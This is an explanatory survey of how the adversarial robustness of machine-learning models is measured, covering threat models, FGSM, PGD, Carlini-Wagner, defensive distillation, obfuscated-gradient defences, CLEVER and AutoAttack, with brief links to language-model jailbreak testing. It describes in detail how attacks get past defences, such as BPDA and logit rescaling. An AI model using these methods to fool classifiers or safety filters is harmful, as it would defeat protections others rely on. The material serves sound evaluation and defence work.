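# Measuring the adversarial robustness of machine-learning models, and making stress tests reproducible

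## What robustness, consistency and reproducibility mean for a model

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. The ordinary test of a model uses unaltered inputs, so it does not measure robustness. For an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, the developer sets aside some labelled pictures before training and afterwards measures the share that the classifier gets right. This share is called the clean accuracy.

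Researchers have studied deliberately misleading inputs since at least 2004. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that image-recognition networks misclassified pictures that people could not distinguish from correctly classified originals. People who test language models now work on the same problem, where the altered input is a prompt and the failure may be a harmful reply.

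Measuring robustness matters for security, but it also matters where nobody is attacking, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out. A system that fails once in a billion random cases will almost certainly pass a random test of a million trials, which has just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. An attacker searches for that case directly. If a strong attacker cannot make the system fail, it probably won't fail by chance either.

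### Perturbations and threat models

A perturbation is a change to a model's input or working conditions that should not change the correct answer. For pictures, researchers usually use a distance to decide which changes qualify. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a perturbation is a second list of the same length to add to the first. The L-infinity distance (L∞) is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

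L∞ and L2 distance can rank the same changes in opposite order. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 values), changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on both measures. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8. An L∞ limit of 0.2 therefore allows the faint change to the whole image but forbids the larger change to one pixel.

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and in how many tries. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify malware as harmless, not to classify harmless programs as malware. For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by setting a maximum distance between the original and altered images,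 written as ε (epsilon).

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel affects the model's error, and use it to find changes that cause a mistake. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers the model learned in training).

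Researchers mostly test models in the white-box setting, although black-box attacks are closer to what most real attackers can do. This is partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper that applies these concepts to language models, argues that white-box access also permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. It adds the attacker's computing effort to the description of an attack, since running an attack for a day is a different test from running it for a minute.

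Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to check or easy to refute, because an attacker without limits could replace the whole picture. The threat model also settles some apparent disagreements between teams. If a developer claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in L2 distance, and another team fools the model with changes of up to 0.1 in L∞ distance, that team has learned something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim.

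Distance limits represent real attackers only crudely, since an attacker can also rotate a picture or stick tape on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limits as precise enough for research that builds on earlier results. They judge that a model that fails under small-distance changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though a model that withstands small-distance changes may still fail elsewhere.

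### Robust accuracy, from above and from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. For a classifier c, test inputs x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N, and an L∞ limit of ε:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × (number of inputs xᵢ for which c(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε)

Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is its L∞ size. The allowed perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives the same relation in terms of errors, where robust error (one minus robust accuracy) is never below ordinary error and equals it when ε is zero.

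Robustness is hard to check because it must hold for every allowed perturbation. Even if an attacker may only raise each of 784 pixels by ε, lower it by ε or leave it alone, one picture has about 10³⁷⁴ altered versions. Exact checking is intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, so testers run an attack, which is a search procedure that looks for one successful perturbation per picture.

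If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right and an attack finds a successful perturbation for 400 of those 900, the classifier is not robust on those 400. A different attack might still succeed on the other 500, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a stronger attack breaks 80 more pictures, this upper bound drops to 42%, and no attack can raise it. Some defences can also make an attack fail by making the gradient useless without removing the successful perturbations, which is called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

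A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a verification program proves for 350 of 1,000 test pictures that no perturbation within ε changes the model's correct answer, robust accuracy is at least 35%. This proven share is the certified accuracy. It holds against any attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented, whereas the share that survives testing covers only the attacks tried. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) sets out this difference formally (ℓp is the family of distances that includes L2 and L∞). Certified accuracy can be far below the true robust accuracy. The public benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) leaves out certified figures because they are often serious underestimates, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. A proof also covers only the listed test pictures, not new ones that users supply.

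A tester can also look for the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that makes the model err on a given input. Attacks can also give only an upper bound on its size. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimated it for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their search method gave an average of 0.20 of the image's L2 norm, while an older, slower method gave 0.25. The network and the distance measure were the same, so the difference comes from the search method. The true minimum may be below 0.20, since their method isn't guaranteed to find it.

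### The linear case

No search is needed for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. It picks one class if the score f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative, and the decision boundary lies where the score is zero.

Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input number may move by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every number by the full ε, each in the direction that its weight's sign makes harmful. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. To reach the boundary this must equal |f(x)|, so the smallest sufficient L∞ change is

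ε* = |f(x)| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A linear model with weights w = (2, −1, 1) and bias b = −0.5 gives the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) a score of 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The absolute weights add up to 4, so the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary is ε* = 0.6/4 = 0.15. Moving each number by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the score gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.05), where the score is exactly zero, and any further step in that direction changes the class. In L2, the attacker moves straight towards the boundary, and the distance is |f(x)| divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights, here 0.6/√6, or about 0.245. For a linear model, the formula gives both a change that reaches the boundary and a proof that no smaller change does, so the upper and lower bounds on the distance are equal.

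The same formula shows why a model with many inputs is fragile. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the score is 1. With 100 inputs, the absolute weights add up to 1, and the attacker must change every pixel by 1, from black to white. With 10,000 inputs, they add up to 100, and a change of 0.01 per pixel is enough. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a change of about 0.0007 per input is enough, which is about a sixth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit picture file can record.

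Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing each of n inputs by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average weight size. The possible movement grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Random noise does far less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel, so a test with random noise will miss the model's weakness to deliberate changes. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the typical effect on the score grows only with the square root of n. With 10,000 equal weights, a deliberate change therefore has a hundred times the effect of a typical random one.

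"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested deliberately altered pictures on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original pictures to 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel, although people can still read the altered pictures easily. The paper also claims that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but this experiment alone cannot settle that hypothesis.

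### Running it again, and letting others run it

Robust accuracy measures whether a model's answers stay correct when its inputs are altered. It is easily confused with consistency, which is whether the model behaves the same when run again on the same input, and with reproducibility, which is whether another team measuring the model gets the same value. A classifier that labels one altered 3 as a 7 on every run is consistent but not robust. A chatbot that gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt in three tries out of ten is inconsistent, but the measurement is reproducible, because two teams that each send the prompt a thousand times will both report about 30%.

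Nondeterminism means that a model gives different outputs for the same input and settings. This can happen with language models even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove random choice. Outcome consistency is how regularly a system gets the same result, success or failure, when it repeats a task. An agent can be nondeterministic and still have consistent outcomes, for example if it words its messages differently each time but always books the right flight.

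In *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, defines three terms for measurements by different teams. An artifact is anything digital that a study used or produced, such as code, data or a trained model.

| Term | Who measures, and with what | In a robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team, with the same setup | The authors rerun their attack with a new seed, the number that starts the random-number generator |
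| Reproducibility | Another team, with the authors' artifacts | A second laboratory downloads the model and the attack code and runs them |
| Replicability | Another team, with artifacts it developed independently | A second laboratory writes the attack and trains the model from the published description |

In May 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so older papers may use the terms the other way round. Replication also takes far more work than reproduction. Carlini and colleagues report that a team examining the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking the rebuilt versions, and they therefore urge developers to release both code and trained models.

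### One success in ten tries, or ten out of ten

If a system behaves differently from run to run, its success rate depends on the number of tries and how many of them must succeed. The any-of-k rate is the share of cases with at least one success in k tries, and the all-of-k rate is the share in which all k tries succeed. If each independent try succeeds with probability 0.3, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the probability that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The any-of-k rate matters to an attacker who can retry, because one harmful reply is enough, while the all-of-k rate matters to a user who needs dependable service.

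These rates depend heavily on the tries being independent. If an attack instead always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, a single try still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but the any-of-ten and all-of-ten rates are both 30%. The single-try average is therefore not enough to work out either rate, and the tester has to repeat each case and count the successes.

### How precise a measured rate is

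ACM's definitions require another team to obtain the result "with stated precision", and the precision of a success rate depends first on the number of trials. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety tests for language models, gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The measured attack success rate (the share of attempted harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful) is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%.

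This is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true rate at which 75 or more successes in 150 trials would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 75 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Over many experiments, at least 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate.

Two careful teams can thus get different results by chance alone. If the true rate is 50% and each team draws its own 150 prompts, their results will differ by ten percentage points or more in about 9% of such comparisons. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many prompts. Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used sets of harmful prompts hold 100 to 500. When the rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about ten points either way with 100 prompts and four or five with 500. Trying each of 15 prompts ten times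 does not give 150 independent trials, because tries on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

The interval also covers only the chance variation in which test items were sampled. It does not account for a different kind of prompt, a different judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure) or a weak attack. A test on 10,000 pictures can measure the share that a model still classifies correctly under one attack to within about one percentage point, but a better attack can still reduce that share from 50% to almost zero.

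## Accuracy under attack, and defences that only looked robust (2013 to 2018)

Between 2013 and 2018, better attacks kept lowering the robustness figures that developers had reported for their defences, sometimes to zero. Researchers mostly measured robustness either by the smallest change to an input that makes the model err, called the minimal perturbation, or by the model's accuracy when an attacker can change inputs only up to a fixed limit, called the budget.

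### The distance to the nearest mistake

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured the minimal perturbation. For a picture x and a chosen wrong class t, they looked for the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that makes the classifier assign x + r to class t while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a substitute:

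c·|r| + loss(x + r, t)

The loss is small when the model gives class t a high probability, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The search tries different values of c to find a small change that produces class t. It would find the smallest such change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the search may not find the smallest one.

Their main measurements used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each model they reported the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, needed to reduce its accuracy on the training pictures to 0%. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units had a test error of 1.54% and needed a distortion of only 0.065. Random noise more than four times as large (0.3) made it misclassify only 4.3% of pictures. A linear classifier with heavily restricted weights had a test error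 of 20% but needed a distortion of 0.14. On this measure, the most accurate of the six models was less than half as robust as the least accurate.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the experiment on a network with the same layer sizes and found an average distortion of 0.089 over 900 altered pictures, 37% higher than the original result. We can't tell from the two averages alone whether the newer network was more robust, the newer search was weaker, or the two teams computed distortion differently. Papers report distortion as either a root-mean-square change or an L2 distance, and the two are easy to confuse. A root-mean-square change of 0.065 over 784 pixels is an L2 distance of 0.065 × 28 = 1.82.

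Szegedy and colleagues also found that altered pictures transfer between models. Pictures altered to fool the network with 200-unit layers also fooled a network with 100-unit layers 20.3% of the time. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, alter pictures to fool it, and try them on the real target.

### One gradient step at a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, needs only one gradient calculation per picture:

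x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss for the correct class y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient. FGSM raises a pixel by ε if brightening it increases the loss, and lowers it by ε if brightening reduces the loss. The formula is exact for a linear classifier with two classes but only an approximation for a neural network, because the gradient may change over the step.

FGSM yields accuracy at a fixed budget rather than the smallest change that causes an error. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of original and FGSM-altered pictures, a form of adversarial training, and its error rate on altered pictures fell to 17.9%.

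That figure measures resistance to the attack used in training, and a different attack may succeed much more often. A network can learn to resist FGSM by curving its loss surface near each training image so that the gradient there points in a direction useless to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM was not designed to be a strong attack, and they advise against evaluating a defence with it alone.

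### Many steps, and training against them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It usually starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original picture. Each step moves every pixel by an amount α in the direction that increases the loss, then brings any pixel outside the allowed distance back to the limit. If a pixel's original value is 0.50 and the allowed distance is 0.03, it can end anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53. The tester can restart the search from other random points and count the model as failing on that picture if any run succeeds.

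Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for both testing and training. They wrote the training objective as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation δ with the highest loss, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing model parameters θ that make this highest loss small on average. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions. The method depends on a good attack, because training lowers the wrong loss if PGD misses the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures altered with FGSM at large budgets had no robustness to PGD.

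They tested their PGD-trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with these results:

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255, about 0.031) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, fewer steps (40 on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, more steps (100 on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
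| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

Two teams could thus correctly measure the same CIFAR-10 network at the same perturbation budget and report accuracies of 56.1% and 45.8%. The lower figure is closer to the true robust accuracy.

To test whether a stronger attack could lower accuracy much further, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that this doesn't rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss.

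### Accuracy-budget curves

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD at a range of budgets, which gives a curve of accuracy against budget. Their MNIST network was trained with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed that value, which testing at 0.3 alone would not have shown.

Ranking two models by their accuracy at one perturbation budget can also mislead a user who cares about a different budget. Suppose the smallest L∞ perturbation that fools model A is 0.01 on five of ten test pictures and 0.09 on the other five, while for model B it is 0.04 on all ten. Model B is then more accurate under attack at a budget of 0.02, but model A is more accurate at 0.05.

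| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 | 50% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean minimal distance | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Model B is better at a budget of 0.02 but useless at 0.05. Model A has the larger mean minimal distance, although a tiny change breaks half of its pictures. This mean equals the area under the accuracy-budget curve, which for model A is 0.01 × 100% + 0.08 × 50% = 0.05. The mean therefore combines all budgets, including ones that the threat model may rule out.

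The ranking of real models can also change with the perturbation budget. At a budget of zero, meaning unaltered pictures, the CIFAR-10 network was more accurate with ordinary training (95.2%) than with PGD training (87.3%). At 8/255, the PGD-trained network is far more accurate, because strong attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to nearly 0%.

A curve can also reveal an impossible result. In 2015, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, testing only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has to give the same answer to all of them, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

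### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the minimal distance with a stronger search. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, 0)

The Z values are logits, the raw class scores that the network's final softmax step turns into probabilities. Z_t is the target's logit and Z_other is the highest logit of any other class. If these are 2 and 7, f is 5, and it reaches zero when the two logits are equal. A small c favours tiny changes that may not alter the class, while a large c makes the search move too fast towards the target and overshoot. The attack therefore looks for the best c in 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. It also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w,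 so it never has to clip pixel values.

Using logits made the attack much more successful. Carlini and Wagner also tried the same formula with probabilities instead. On MNIST, with the hardest target class for each picture, the probability version succeeded in 18% of cases and the logit version in 100%. The probability version still had the lower mean distance, 2.93 against 6.03, because the mean covers only successful attacks. A mean minimal distance is therefore misleading without the attack's success rate.

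Even when attacks succeed on every input, the mean distance depends on which attack is used. On the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool gave a mean L2 distance of 0.85 and the Carlini-Wagner attack gave 0.17.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner's main test case was defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues that changes how the softmax works during training. The softmax gives class i the probability

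e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to label the training pictures with probabilities instead of single classes. A second network of the same size then learns from these labels, also at T = 100. In use, the developer sets its temperature back to 1.

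Defensive distillation appeared to work very well, reducing the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM.

The reason was mostly numerical. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times as large, to make up for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. At T = 1, a gap of 5 between two logits has become a gap of 500, and e⁻⁵⁰⁰ is so small that the usual 32-bit number format rounds it to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged.

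In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke the defence by scaling the logits back down and making two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded on 100% of images.

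With randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the mean L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner regard this as marginal, which seems fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Both increases are far short of the near-immunity that the original tests had suggested. Carlini and Wagner also could not explain why scaling the logits down did not make FGSM work again.

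### The ICLR 2018 defences

Defensive distillation was an early case of a common problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defences' developers had chosen.

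Thermometer encoding shows how such a defence blocks an attack. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They used the real encoding to compute the model's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

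Some defences change the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. In this case the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Other defences pass the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control, and the attack replaces or rewrites that calculation. The figures for four of the defences are:

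| Defence | What obstructed the gradient | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Step-like encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting (ImageNet, a large photograph collection) | Step-like and random processing | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
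| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | Very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

The result for random resizing holds even when the attack must succeed ten times out of ten. With thermometer encoding, the model was less accurate under attack than with adversarial training alone, which kept about 47% accuracy at the same budget. The developers had trained their model against a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a strong one.

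Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. Both used adversarial training, and one was Mądry and colleagues' method. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives independent evidence that adversarial training works. It uses formal verification to prove that adversarial training raised the distortion needed to create an adversarial example by a factor of 4.2.

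Gradient masking remained hard to diagnose. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that a tester who suspects masking still has to design a special attack, which takes time. The paper proposes measuring the degree of masking directly, so that testers could compare networks without designing a new attack for each.

### CLEVER, a score without an attack

Attacks give only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, so a tester might prefer to estimate a lower bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score to do this. The score starts from the lead of the predicted class c over another class j, g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). If the lead is 2 at the original picture and can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, the attacker must move the picture by at least 2/10 = 0.2 to erase the lead. For a linear model, this ratio is exactly the distance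 to the decision boundary.

In a neural network the steepness varies from place to place, and the bound needs its maximum in the region around the picture. CLEVER estimates this maximum from random samples:

1. Choose a batch of random points within a distance R of the picture and compute the size of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep the largest value in the batch, and repeat for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these largest values. Extreme-value theory uses this distribution for the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit, and the fitted limit serves as the estimate of the maximum steepness.
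4. Divide the lead at the original picture by this estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

If the samples miss the steepest places, the score is too high. For example, if the lead is 2 and the true steepness is 10, the safe distance is 0.2, but an estimated steepness of 4 gives a score of 0.5.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs an extreme case by putting a staircase function in front of an ordinary vulnerable network to round each pixel to one of 255 steps. This hardly changes the network's behaviour, since picture files have about that precision already, but it makes the gradient zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER samples gradients at random points, which almost never land on a jump, so it gives the network the highest possible score. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with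 jumps, but replacing the jumps with steep ramps satisfies the theory, and random points will still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. Goodfellow's more practical concern is that rounding inside the computer can accidentally have the same effect without CLEVER detecting it.

CLEVER's developers replied later that year with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The paper added BPDA, which lets the score use a smooth substitute for a step-like input transformation, and derived a second version of the score for functions that can be differentiated twice. BPDA helps only if the tester knows about the transformation, so masking can still go unnoticed, and a high CLEVER score is still an estimate, not a guarantee.

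### Sanity checks on an attack

If an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is poor. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several tests to tell these apart.

An attack with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture, so it must reduce accuracy to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve of accuracy against budget until the attack succeeds on every picture. The curve must never rise, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

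An attack should not get weaker with more steps. If single-step FGSM beats PGD at the same budget, PGD has probably got stuck, often because the gradient is misleading. The tester should also double the number of steps. If accuracy falls further, the attack had not finished. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, so stopping at 7 would have overstated the network's robustness.

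A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, since a white-box attacker can use black-box methods too. If the black-box attack does better, the gradient is hindering the white-box attack, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its developers' own results. Adversarial pictures made using another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. A cruder version of the check is to try at least 10,000 random changes per picture, which should succeed less often than the white-box attack.

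Carlini and colleagues also advise testers to count a picture as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 pictures, with 10 in common. Either attack alone leaves accuracy at 60%, but together they break 70 pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every check, and they note that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training with PGD, do not meet every item on the list. Teams using the checks also still choose and tune their own attacks, which is a source of disagreement. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks from 2020, was meant to reduce it.

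## Standard attack suites and public leaderboards (2019 onwards)

AutoAttack replaces the tester's choice of attacks and settings with four fixed attacks, so two teams testing the same model should get nearly the same figure. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) after finding that even developers who tried to follow the checklist by Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness. They thought this happened because testers had to retune each attack for every new defence.

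### Setting the step size without tuning

The step size strongly affects how well PGD works. If the steps are too large, the search keeps jumping past the best point, and if they are too small, it runs out of steps before getting there. Auto-PGD (APGD), the core of AutoAttack, starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel, and halves them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

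- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss.
- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, APGD takes 19 steps. If 14 or fewer of them increased the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. The intervals get shorter over the run so that the search can explore early on and then converge.

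Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The usual cross-entropy loss fails when a network's logits are very large, because the gradient rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

DLR = −(Z_y − Z_other) / (Z₁ − Z₃)

Z_y is the correct class's logit, Z_other is the highest logit of any other class, and Z₁ and Z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 7, 5 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(7 − 5)/(7 − 1), or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive when the model's answer is wrong.

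The new loss, DLR, lowered accuracy more than APGD's new step rule did. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

### Four attacks on every picture

AutoAttack consists of:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
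3. FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradient, so gradient masking cannot mislead it. It makes up to 5,000 queries to the model per picture.

A picture counts as robust only if the model classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, and it keeps the test from depending on any single attack, since individual attacks often fail. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a perturbation limit of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

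| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
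| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Square Attack was the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks against the k-winners-take-all network, while FAB did not fool it on any image. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that the network defended with neural level sets was almost immune.

Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, it reduced accuracy to within 0.3 percentage points of the full suite's result. On one of the other six, the suite's three remaining attacks lowered accuracy by a further 4.3 points. Square Attack was the best or joint best attack on all nine MNIST networks.

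Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST network's accuracy dropped from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception scored 0.03 points above its reported figure, and its developers had already used an attack that took much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

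The attack may not account for all of these differences, because some developers had tested their models on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models from released code. These factors could explain a gap of a point or two, but are unlikely to explain one of 30 points.

### The rules of RobustBench

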